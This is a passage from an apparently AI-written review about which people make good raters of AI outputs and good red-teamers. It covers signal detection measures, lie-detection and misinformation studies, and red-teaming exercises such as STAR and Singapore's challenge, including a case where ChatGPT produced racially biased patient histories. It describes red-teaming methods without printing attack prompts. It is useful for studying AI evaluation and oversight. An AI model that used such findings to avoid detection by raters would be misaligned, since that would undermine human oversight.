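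Other research finds that people distrust AI instead. Beck and colleagues describe earlier work in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than humans overall. Such people would reject more of its outputs, both good and bad. An "AI" label can therefore raise or lower people's trust, depending partly on what they have seen the system do.

The teachers' study can't show whether the "AI" label affected teachers' discrimination or their threshold for overruling a score, because every score in it was wrong. The label didn't change the student's work, so the simplest explanation is that teachers wanted more evidence before overruling an AI system. But they may also have read the work less carefully once they thought a machine had checked it. To find out, researchers could add some correct scores under both labels. If teachers were only more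 reluctant to overrule AI, they would also leave more of its correct scores alone. If they were reading less carefully, the "AI" label would make them worse at telling correct scores from wrong ones.

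## How much do raters differ, and what predicts the difference besides expertise?

Persuasive outputs, rare faults and tedious corrections affect almost everyone who checks AI outputs, but people doing the same job under the same conditions still get different scores. If these differences lasted, a company could hire the high scorers. One test can't show whether they last, because a high score may come from luck or, if the test counts only the faults a rater catches, from a habit of rejecting outputs. Researchers have rarely tested the same raters of AI outputs twice, so most evidence on lasting differences comes from other kinds of judgement.

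### Lie detection

Lie-detection experiments set a task that resembles a rater's. A person watches a stranger make a statement and decides whether it is true, and the researcher knows the answer. In the experiments pooled by *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), people were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If a lie counts as a bad output, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate 39%, so people could barely tell lies from truths ($d'$ of about 0.2) and leaned towards believing the speaker ($c$ of about +0.18).

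An average this low could hide a few excellent judges. To find out, one has to subtract luck from the spread of scores. On a test of $n$ statements, where people get a share $p$ right on average,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{ability}} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

When people judge 20 statements each and average 54% correct, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation were 12 points, the standard deviation of ability would be only about 4.5 points. Among 100 people of identical ability, the top scorer would typically get a little over 80% by luck.

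In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo corrected for luck across 247 samples of judges. The remaining differences in ability were tiny, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point in the share of lies detected. People differed much more in how readily they believed what they heard. If one person catches many more liars than another, the likely reasons are luck and a greater readiness to call something a lie.

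Lie detection may be an unusually bad task for finding talented judges, because liars give few reliable signs for anyone to read. Many faults in AI outputs are easier to verify. For example, anyone who adds up the charges can find that a program left out a refund, so people who check more carefully may do better.

#### The search for wizards

Some psychologists believe a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported finding 29 such "wizards" among about 12,000 professionals.

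In a group that large, some people will look like wizards by chance, even if no one has unusual ability. Suppose 12,000 people, each with a 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, take a test of ten statements. About 240 of them will get at least nine right. If those 240 take two more tests of ten, about 40 will get at least eight right on one or both.

Critics made a similar calculation for the real wizards. They found that if 114 of the 12,000 professionals had completed all three tests, that would be enough to produce 29 wizards, even if the professionals were no more accurate than the students in earlier research. Nobody outside the project knew how many had completed all three, and the critics and O'Sullivan disagreed about how the researchers had chosen people for the later tests. A company that tries out thousands of raters and keeps the best thirty has the same problem. Unless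 it records how many people took each test, it can't work out how many good scores to expect from luck.

A fairer method is to choose people on one set of tests and judge them on another. Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, and identified two correctional officers as experts. They were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and about 90% accurate in the second. The second score is more convincing because the officers were selected on the first, which luck could have raised. Exceptional judges may therefore exist, but if they are this rare, searching for them would be an expensive way to staff a rating team.

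### Face recognition

People vary widely in how well they tell faces apart, and tests can identify those who are good at it. Airports and police forces could use such tests, since people often check the matches that facial-recognition systems propose. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi, in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test. The highest scorers, sometimes called super-recognisers, were much more likely than others to see facial similarities as the algorithms did. Dobolyi says that reviewers need a measured level of ability, just as AI models do.

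However, a reviewer who often agrees with an algorithm may not catch its mistakes. Suppose an algorithm and a reviewer each misjudge 5% of pairs of faces. If they never misjudge the same pair, they agree on 90% of pairs and the reviewer catches all of the algorithm's mistakes. If they always misjudge the same pairs, they agree on every pair and the reviewer catches none of the mistakes. The study therefore gives good reason to expect super-recognisers to be accurate overall, but not on the pairs the algorithm gets wrong.

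Dobolyi and his colleagues compared six systems and found that some matched human judgements more closely than others. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether people were comparing Black or white faces. A reviewer who works well with one system might therefore be less useful with another.

The face test measures the skill that the job requires, which is probably why it is useful. Researchers still tend to use several tests before calling someone a super-recogniser. Nobody has shown that one short test could identify good raters of AI outputs, and "noticing what is wrong with an answer" may be several skills.

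### Bookkeepers and the corrections that lasted

An accounting study comes much closer to a rater's ordinary work. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed records from Docyt, a company whose software categorises businesses' financial transactions. Bookkeepers confirm or correct each category. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 checks and confirmed the software's answer 71% of the time. The study counted a correction as having survived if no other reviewer later overturned it.

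Each bookkeeper also received a score for each client, based only on behaviour. The score was higher when the bookkeeper decided quickly, rarely reconsidered and gave the same verdict many times in a row. Work with high scores had worse results, with 68.8% of corrections remaining in place, compared with 98.7% for work with low scores.

Among the bookkeepers who seldom revised their own decisions, Sinha and Pandey then separated those they called experts from those they called overconfident.

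| Group | Reviewer-client pairs | Behaviour score | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

Survival was also nearly the same for bookkeepers in their first week with a client (98.6%) as for those past their sixteenth week. Sinha and Pandey conclude that good judgement is a stable trait that companies should select for, because people don't acquire it on the job.

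The gap in the table comes partly from how Sinha and Pandey grouped the pairs. They put a pair in the first group if at least 85% of its corrections survived and in the second if fewer did, so the first group's figure had to be high and the second's lower. But the cutoff doesn't explain why the second figure is as low as 5.2%.

Extreme scores are easy to get on a very short test, as with the wizards, and small numbers of corrections might explain the low survival rates of the 577 "overconfident" pairs. About 157,000 of the checks were corrections, and Sinha and Pandey put overall survival at 98.4%, which implies that other reviewers overturned only about 2,500. Even if all of those belonged to the 577 pairs, each pair would average between four and five overturned corrections in six months. Since few of their corrections survived, these bookkeepers can have made hardly any. Sinha and Pandey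 required at least 20 checks from each pair but set no minimum number of corrections, so someone who made two corrections and had both overturned would score 0%.

The second group may therefore consist largely of people who approved nearly everything. They would also score highest on consistency, because approving every transaction produces one long run of the same verdict. Approving nearly everything could be a serious fault, but it would need a different remedy from confidently making wrong corrections.

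#### What survival leaves out

Survival measures how often a bookkeeper was right to reject the software's answer. It leaves out wrong answers that the bookkeeper confirmed, so it can be misleading. Raters A and B have the same $d'$. If each judges 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones, A rejects 70 outputs and is right about 60 of them (86%), while B rejects 130 and is right about 90 (69%). By Sinha and Pandey's cut-off, A would be an expert and B would be overconfident, although B catches 50% more bad outputs than A.

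Very high survival could mean that the bookkeepers were excellent or that few people rechecked their work. A wrong correction also survives if the second reviewer shares the first one's misconception. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge the problem of shared misconceptions, but argue that it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 99.2% and 5.2%. That argument is much weaker if the 5.2% is based on only a few corrections per pair.

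The flat trend in survival across tenure is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Survival started at 98.6%, so it could rise by at most 1.4 percentage points. Tenure also restarted with each client, so a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience could be in "week one". Sinha and Pandey did not split the tenure figures by group, so nobody can tell whether the "overconfident" bookkeepers were poor from the start, as the paper concludes.

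The study also doesn't test whether the trait belongs to the person. The same bookkeeper could be an "expert" with one client and "overconfident" with another. A direct test would check whether survival with one client predicts survival with the next, or whether the first three months predict the following three. It would also need an independent accountant to recheck a random sample of confirmations, because the missed errors are among them.

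Both researchers work for Docyt, which has a commercial interest in learning which human checks it can do without. But they report results unfavourable to their own behaviour score, and their most credible finding is that speed and consistency didn't identify good reviewers. On hard cases, the correlation between the behaviour score and catching errors was just 0.07.

### Analytical thinking and education

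The largest body of evidence separating ability from readiness to accept comes from misinformation research. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments in which people judged news headlines as true or false. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements and were right about 68% of the time. Sultan and colleagues fitted one signal detection model to all the judgements to estimate how much each personal characteristic added when the others were held constant.

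Analytical thinking had the largest effect on discrimination. The experiments measured it with the cognitive reflection test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

| Characteristic | Effect on discrimination (95% interval) | Effect on readiness to say "true" (95% interval) |
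|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Greater age | +0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| More education | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |

People who scored well on the reflection test had a higher $d'$ and a lower $c$. If a false headline counts as a bad output, both would help them catch faults. Education had little or no effect on $d'$ but slightly raised $c$. More educated people were better at recognising true headlines and worse at recognising false ones, because they were more willing to believe headlines in general. An employer who asks for a degree could therefore get raters who are slightly more trusting but little or no better at telling good from bad. General education is different from knowledge of the subject, though, so this result is little evidence of whether a biologist can check biology.

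The reflection test might plausibly work for AI outputs too, because a rater often has to doubt a result that looks right, such as a test that passes or a total that seems reasonable, and the bat and ball question requires the same kind of doubt. But high scorers may also know more about current affairs or be quicker at reasoning generally, and the headline experiments can't fully separate these explanations. The age result is a reason to be careful about applying the findings to AI outputs. Older people may judge news well because they have followed it for longer, which wouldn't help them find a fault in a program.

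People were also readier to accept headlines that suited their politics, especially if they scored well on the reflection test. When judging, for example, whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is fair, a good reasoner might be better than most people at defending the answer they already preferred.

#### Beliefs about the subject

*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* used the same signal detection approach for health claims. Belief in pseudoscience influenced discrimination most, though its effect was modest. Personal characteristics were only weakly associated with response bias. A rater who holds false beliefs about medicine presumably uses them to judge medical claims, so an employer might learn more from a few questions about common misconceptions than from a question about qualifications.

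The health study also describes earlier work showing that a person's threshold can depend on the claim. Researchers compared how readily people accepted claims for and against COVID-19 vaccines. The difference better predicted who would believe misinformation than discrimination did. Averaging a person's two thresholds into a single $c$ could make them look neutral. The same might happen with a rater who is strict about a chatbot's politics and lenient about its medical advice.

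### People who use language models often

Familiarity with AI outputs seems a natural thing to look for in a rater. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a very large difference between people with and without it. They paid freelancers to judge whether articles of under a thousand words were written by a human or a language model. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

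Of the first five people hired, four rarely or never used language models for writing, and they performed close to chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, and they performed just as well.

| Readers | AI articles recognised | Human articles mistaken for AI | Pooled $d'$ |
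|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use language models for writing | 56.7% | about 52% | about 0.1 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 3.3% | about 3.3 |

Nine people is a tiny sample, but each person judged 60 articles, so luck can't plausibly explain a gap this size. Russell and colleagues also predicted that the last four readers would succeed based on their backgrounds, instead of choosing the best scorers afterwards. Still, their correct prediction doesn't show what caused the difference. The successful readers used language models for editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they may have been unusually attentive readers before they used one.

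In their explanations, the inexperienced readers took any fancy word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI. The experienced ones had learned which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

Some of this knowledge went out of date quickly. One of the five readers recognised 26 of the 30 articles by GPT-4o but only 5 of the 30 by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none after Russell and colleagues had o1-pro disguise its style. With the usual correction for extreme scores, that reader's $d'$ fell from about 2.5 to 1.2 and then to roughly zero. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the reader relying too much on signs of informality. The other four still did well, and the majority vote of all five was wrong about only one of the study's 300 articles.

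Recognising that a machine wrote something is a different skill from recognising that it is bad. Raters usually know that the output came from an AI system, and a paragraph full of words like "testament" and "crucial" may be entirely correct. The closest evidence on faults comes from the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which skill in Python predicted who repaired defects but frequent use of AI agents did not. With 36 participants, that study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from frequent use, but it would probably have detected one as large as Russell and colleagues found.

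Even the ability to recognise AI authorship may be narrow. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into small online groups and asked them afterwards which teammates had been AI agents. Participants identified 31.7% of the agents and mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.12. A computer program could classify the teammates very accurately from the same messages, so the conversations did contain useful clues. Participants paid attention to how fast, fluent or scripted a teammate seemed, but these impressions were only weakly related to whether the teammate was an AI.

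Yan and colleagues conclude that everyone was about equally bad, with no minority of good detectors. Their data can't support that conclusion because each person made only two judgements, so an excellent detector could easily have scored the same as someone guessing at random.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

A company might also ask applicants how much they know about AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13 right on average but thought they had got 16.5.

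People who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). They did not perform better (−0.06), and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right (−0.10). A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated their scores, so it is no reason to avoid hiring people who understand AI. The questionnaire also recorded what people said they understood without testing their knowledge. People who overrate their knowledge will probably overrate their scores too, which could produce the correlation even if AI knowledge has no effect. Personal differences are also hard to detect in the scores when everyone has the same chatbot and many people simply accept its answers.

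*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found the same weakness in self-reports among students using a language model for a science task. Their ratings of their own AI skills and of how well they monitor their own thinking didn't predict how they used the model or how well they did.

Yan and colleagues gave some participants a test of AI literacy before the group task. Among 349 people, scores correlated only weakly (0.075) with the ability to recognise AI teammates. But each person made just two judgements, so the measure of ability was mostly noise. If its reliability was 0.05, a true correlation of about 0.34 would have shrunk to 0.075. We therefore still know almost nothing about how well tested AI knowledge predicts ability, although the evidence is fairly consistent that self-reported literacy is a poor predictor.

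### Does confidence identify the better raters?

Confident raters may not be more accurate than hesitant ones, even if each rater is more accurate on the outputs they feel sure about. A rater may be overconfident about everything and still feel surest when they are right.

In the law school problems, more confident people scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.27), but they also overestimated themselves more. Participants were on average 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones. This implies an average confidence of about 81%, though only 65% of the answers were right. For a typical person, the chance that a right answer had received more confidence than a wrong one was only around 60%. Confidence was therefore a weak guide to which answers were right, and a supervisor who rechecked only the least confident answers would have missed many mistakes.

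An employer could learn little about the accuracy of the readers in Russell and colleagues' study from their average confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers whose accuracy was near chance had an average confidence of 4.03, while those who were nearly always right averaged 4.39.

People seem to judge their own accuracy better when they assess news without AI help. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found that people in every demographic group had good awareness of how well they could tell true news from false. Democrats were better at telling them apart, but they were not more aware of how well they did it. AI help may make people worse at judging their own accuracy because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer seem as convincing as a right one, though the news and logic studies differ in too many ways to test that.

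The way an AI's work is displayed can also change raters' confidence without changing their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of an AI agent's work that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If two raters use different software, one may be more confident only because the display is clearer.

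### Time spent

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment on news judgements. People under time pressure were as inclined to call news false as the others were, but they were worse at telling true news from false. A company that pays raters by the item encourages them to hurry, so it may be lowering their $d'$, and asking them to be stricter would not raise it.

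The slowest raters aren't necessarily the best. The experimenters imposed the time limit, whereas on the job a rater may take longer because they are checking carefully, confused, or taking a break. In the reading and programming experiments by Wen and colleagues, people worked at least as long on the more persuasive outputs but made more mistakes. Time is more useful for detecting raters who didn't do the work, since even a skilled rater can't read a two-page answer in three seconds.

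### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks the candidate predictors by strength of evidence, and separately shows how closely each test resembled judging AI outputs with known faults.

| Predictor | What it seems to predict | Strength of evidence | Closeness to judging AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | Better discrimination and a readiness to reject | Strong: 31 experiments | Distant: news headlines |
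| Education | A slight readiness to accept, with little effect on discrimination | Strong: the same 31 experiments | Distant: news headlines |
| Enough time | Better discrimination | Moderate: an experiment that varied the time allowed | Distant: news |
| Favourable attitude to AI | Acceptance of more wrong outputs | Moderate: one large experiment without separate estimates of $d'$ and $c$ | Close: figures that people believed came from AI |
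| Confidence | A slightly better chance of being right | Moderate but mixed | Fairly close: problems solved with a chatbot |
| Frequent use of language models for writing | Much better recognition of AI authorship | Limited: a huge difference among nine people | Fairly distant: AI text, but not its faults |
| Self-reported AI literacy | Overestimation of one's own score | Limited: weak correlations and null results | Fairly close: work done with a chatbot |
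| Speed and consistency at work | Nothing reliable | Weak: one company's records, with a doubtful measure of success | Close: real AI outputs |

If we ranked the predictors by how closely their studies match this question, attitude to AI and the bookkeepers' habits would come first, and analytical thinking would be near the bottom. But neither of the closest studies shows who is better at telling good from bad, because neither gives both hit and false-alarm rates for the people it compares.

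Analytical thinking is therefore the most promising predictor of $d'$, provided that doubting a plausible headline is similar enough to doubting a plausible AI answer. The reflection test may not stay useful for hiring, because its questions are famous and any chatbot can answer them. A company could write new questions, give them to a few hundred applicants and measure each person's $d'$ on two separate sets of AI outputs. It could use the agreement between the two sets to estimate how much raters really differ, then check how much of that difference the reflection scores predict.

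## Are good red-teamers the same people as good raters?

The predictors discussed so far, such as analytical thinking and familiarity with chatbots, concern people who judge outputs they are given. Red-teamers must first make the system fail and then notice that it has. Someone could be inventive at provoking failures but careless about noticing them, or the reverse.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that needed both red-teaming and rating skills. Teams of clinicians, students and technical staff gave ChatGPT clinical tasks, and six medically trained reviewers examined the replies. When asked to invent a patient's history, ChatGPT gave a white patient a supportive family and a teaching job, but described a Black patient as divorced, living alone and on bad terms with relatives. To find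 this problem, someone had to think of comparing the two histories. Each is plausible by itself, so even an excellent doctor who read only one would have had little reason to reject it.

### Why $d'$ fits only one of the skills

Calculating $d'$ requires counts of bad and good outputs, which a fixed test provides but an open-ended search does not. A chatbot can be asked endless questions, so nobody knows how many of its possible answers would be bad or how many good ones a red-teamer correctly left alone. Finding twelve failures in an afternoon might therefore be an excellent result against one model and a poor one against another.

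A red-teamer's ability to recognise rule-breaking can still be measured with $d'$. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each time trying to make it break a particular rule. They then said whether it had broken the rule, and annotators judged the same conversations. Using the annotators' verdicts as the answer key, one could count each red-teamer's hits and false alarms. The scores would not be quite comparable, though, because red-teamers write their own tests, and one who probes subtly will get more borderline replies to judge. Giving everyone the same transcripts would be fairer.

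Annotators read every conversation in STAR, so a failure could count even if the red-teamer had overlooked it. In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, had annotators check only the replies that red-teamers flagged, so any failure a red-teamer produced but didn't notice went uncounted. STAR's success rates therefore mostly reflect how well red-teamers elicit failures, while Singapore's counts also depend on how well they notice them.

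### Counting what red-teamers find

Four measures suit an open-ended search better than $d'$, but a red-teamer can do well on any one of them without being much use.

| Measure | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures per hour | Finding failures quickly | Fifty versions of one failure count as fifty |
| Share of reports confirmed | Careful reporting | People can raise it by reporting only blatant failures |
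| Severity | Finding failures that could do serious harm | Someone has to grade the harm |
| Variety | Searching in many places | The count depends on how finely one divides the kinds |

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid most of their crowd workers for each set of five conversations, and some workers produced attempts quickly by changing a word or two in the same request. IMDA tried to prevent this with its scoring. A confirmed failure earned up to three points, with five extra for covering four of the five kinds of bias, five for every five failures of one kind, and ten for every ten unique failures from a team. However, the organisers limited each attempt to three prompts because they wanted short examples for later tests, so people who were good at long conversations couldn't show that skill.

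The way doubtful cases are counted can change a score substantially. Suppose 100 attempts to break a model produce 60 clear successes and 15 doubtful cases. The success rate is 60% if the doubtful cases count as failures and 75% if they count as successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring identical outputs and found that the scoring method could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

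Instructions matter too. STAR specified which rule people should attack, and the most common themes in the conversations (gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine) reflected those instructions. A fair comparison of two groups of red-teamers would therefore use the same model, instructions, amount of time and judges for both, but few of the comparisons below do.

### How many failures did nobody find?

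Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of faults. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that software engineers use it to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. If most defects were found by only one inspector each, many more probably remain.

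Suppose two red-teamers work independently on the same model. One finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second red-teamer found a third of the first one's failures. If they found a third of all failures, the total must be three times 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{10} = 60.$$

Together they have found 40 different failures, so about 20 remain. The estimate is rough. A common correction for small samples, due to Chapman, gives a total of $(31 \times 21)/11 - 1$, or about 58, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 77. At the lower end, they would already have found every failure.

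Shared habits make the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 90 failures, of which 30 are easy to find and 60 are obscure.

| Failures | Exist | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Obscure | 60 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 90 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The two red-teamers don't copy each other, and within each row their finds overlap only as much as chance would predict. But both do better on the easy failures, so their full lists overlap more than they would if every failure were equally easy to find. The formula again gives 60, which is a third below the true number. The estimate would still be 60 if there were another hundred failures in a language neither red-teamer speaks.

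The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations with two automatic searches, one by label and one by name. Authors need to use only one or the other, so the searches overlapped less than chance would predict, which inflated the estimated total. Two red-teamers who divided the topics between them would inflate the estimate in the same way.

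False reports also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding matches. If only 60% of each red-teamer's reports were genuine, the lists in the example would have about 50 and 33 entries, and the formula would give 165. Annotators should therefore confirm the reports first. They also need a rule for what counts as the same failure, because two insulting remarks about farmers could be one failure or two, whereas a software defect can be identified by its line number.

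### Who finds the failures?

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowd workers in the United States. About 50 of the workers produced around 80% of the attacks. Because the number of attacks doesn't measure skill, Ganguli and colleagues also estimated the harmfulness of the replies each worker got. Some workers were clearly more effective than others.

The harm scores came from a program trained on red-teamers' own choices between replies. The most prolific workers probably supplied most of those choices, so the scores may be skewed towards their idea of harm. Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously and couldn't say whether education or any other part of a worker's background mattered.

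Later public exercises have been much larger but haven't settled the question. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3%, but those totals don't show who succeeded. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an open American qualifier with 457 participants. The organisers drew the team for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers, and Kennedy and colleagues say the team spanned many backgrounds and disciplines. This is mild evidence that good red-teamers don't need to come from one particular profession, but the qualifying tasks involved meal plans, travel advice and television spoilers, where specialist knowledge would rarely help.

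#### Cultural experts and the public

Singapore's exercise comes closer to a comparison. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology looked for cultural bias in four models. In December, 308 people took part in an online version.

| | Experts in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Confirmed | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share confirmed | 60% | 61% |
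| Confirmed per person | 25 | 6 |

The experts' reports were no more likely to be confirmed than the public's. The experts found four times as many failures per person, but they competed in a room for half a day, while the public took part online, could log in at any time over twelve days, and may have spent only a few minutes. We don't know how many hours the online participants spent, so we can't compare the two groups' failures per hour. The online participants also came from fewer countries, and some may have been experts themselves.

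Annotators confirmed 49% of the experts' reports in English and 67% of those in regional languages. IMDA suggests that the models' weaker safeguards in the regional languages and the experts' fluency both contributed to the difference. But IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English reports, while an annotator from each country scored the others, so the English scorers may instead have been stricter.

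#### Security skills

Security professionals look for weaknesses for a living, so one might expect them to be good red-teamers. The nearest recent evidence comes from a contest in which people solved security puzzles with AI help. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people who rated themselves highly on both AI and security contests generally scored best. Among those who knew AI but not security contests, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those who knew neither, 85% solved one puzzle or none.

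The groups were small, with only three people who had reasonable security skills but little knowledge of AI, and two of those three solved at most one puzzle. The participants were also using an AI system rather than attacking one. Knowing how such systems behave may help with both, but the contest can't show that.

#### People from affected groups

STAR offers the best evidence that finding bad AI behaviour and recognising it are separate skills. Weidinger and colleagues asked red-teamers to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups defined by race and gender. Half of these attacks came from members of the targeted group and half from outsiders. The researchers also compared annotators from inside and outside the group.

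| | Members of the group | Outsiders | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers: broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red-teamers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Annotators: said the rule was broken | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in the search, but members were more likely to say that the chatbot had broken a rule. Weidinger and colleagues call the members more sensitive. Without an independent answer key, the gap by itself could equally mean that members had a lower threshold for calling something a violation. But a difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain why members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass.

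The instructions may partly explain the null result for searching. They fixed the rule, the target and how aggressive to be, which left people with experience of a stereotype less room to follow their own ideas. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 red-teamers who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior. The red-teamers used their own experiences of discrimination to decide what to try. The work left some of them stressed and with a worse view of their own group. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether they found more than other people would have.

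None of this shows whether the same individuals are good at both jobs, but STAR's records might. Of its 313 participants, 225 red-teamed and 286 annotated, so at least 198 did both. Weidinger and colleagues compare groups, but one could check whether the people whose attacks succeeded most often were also the better annotators.

### Specialists or a varied team?

The usual argument for specialists is that they can recognise a dangerous answer. When some of their crowd workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the workers knew enough to judge the replies. A layperson might report instructions that sound frightening but wouldn't work, and miss working ones that sound dull.

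Specialists may also think of different attacks. None of the crowd workers asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code, and Ganguli and colleagues suspect that experts might have tried it. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that the crowd's data lacked. Yet specialists from outside computing seem rare in this work. None of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with such experts specifically for red-teaming. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a similar shortage of qualified people for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

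A varied red team can find more distinct failures than a team of similar specialists. Suppose one specialist has found 30 failures. A second specialist also finds 30, but 24 of them are already on the first specialist's list, so the second adds six. A generalist finds 12, of which two are already on the list, and so adds ten. The generalist is therefore the better addition despite finding fewer failures, unless the second specialist's six are far more serious.

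Red teams do seem to leave such gaps. Weidinger and colleagues compared three red-teaming datasets with conversations that ordinary users had flagged. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming dataset. Some of this gap is harmless, because users flag replies that are merely unhelpful, while red-teamers usually look for something worse. But red teams will find few cases of bad advice if they rarely ask for any.

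*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tried the idea by having an AI system write attacks using different personas. Simulated ordinary users succeeded less often than the standard method but wrote more varied prompts. Simulated red-teaming experts did better on both counts, which is some evidence against the view that expertise narrows the search. But the personas could be stereotypical, so the results may reflect how a model imagines experts more than how experts behave.

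A company doesn't have to find both skills in one person, because it can have a varied group search and specialists read the full transcripts, including the conversations that nobody flagged. But the search then lacks the specialist's judgement. A chemist might see that a vague reply had given away one correct step and press on, where a generalist would take it for a refusal and change the subject. A specialist who reads the transcript later can spot the missed opening, but someone then has to try again.

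## How should raters be selected, and how should their judgements be weighted?

A test with known answers can help a company decide which raters to hire and how much each rater's verdict should count, whether it wants one specialist or a varied team. The hit and false-alarm rates that identify a good rater also show how much evidence that rater's verdicts provide.

### A qualification test, step by step

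Suppose a company needs people to check a chatbot's medical answers. It first tests candidates on 40 answers that doctors have confirmed are wrong and 40 they have confirmed are right. The standard error of rater A's $d'$ would then be about 0.34, which is small enough for the company to turn away people who are close to guessing.

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing people on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so that a habit of accepting or rejecting doesn't look like ability. In the paper's experiment, 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices each judged 24 difficult pairs of prints. The experts recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%. On pairs that didn't match, the experts were right 88% of the time and the novices only 48%. A test with only matching pairs would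 have hidden most of the experts' advantage.

Some of the correct answers shown to candidates should look wrong, such as an unusually high dose that is right for a rare condition. Peh and colleagues treat catching errors and leaving correct content alone as separate requirements, and a candidate has to meet both.

Candidates should give a verdict on every answer and say separately whether they were unsure. Otherwise, which candidates score best can depend on how undecided answers are counted. Robson and colleagues describe a handwriting study that let people answer "inconclusive". Professional examiners were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided 23%, while novices were right 80%, wrong 12% and undecided 8%. The novices did better if "inconclusive" counts as a mistake, but the professionals did better if those answers are excluded (95% right against 87%). The groups are almost level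 if each "inconclusive" counts as half right.

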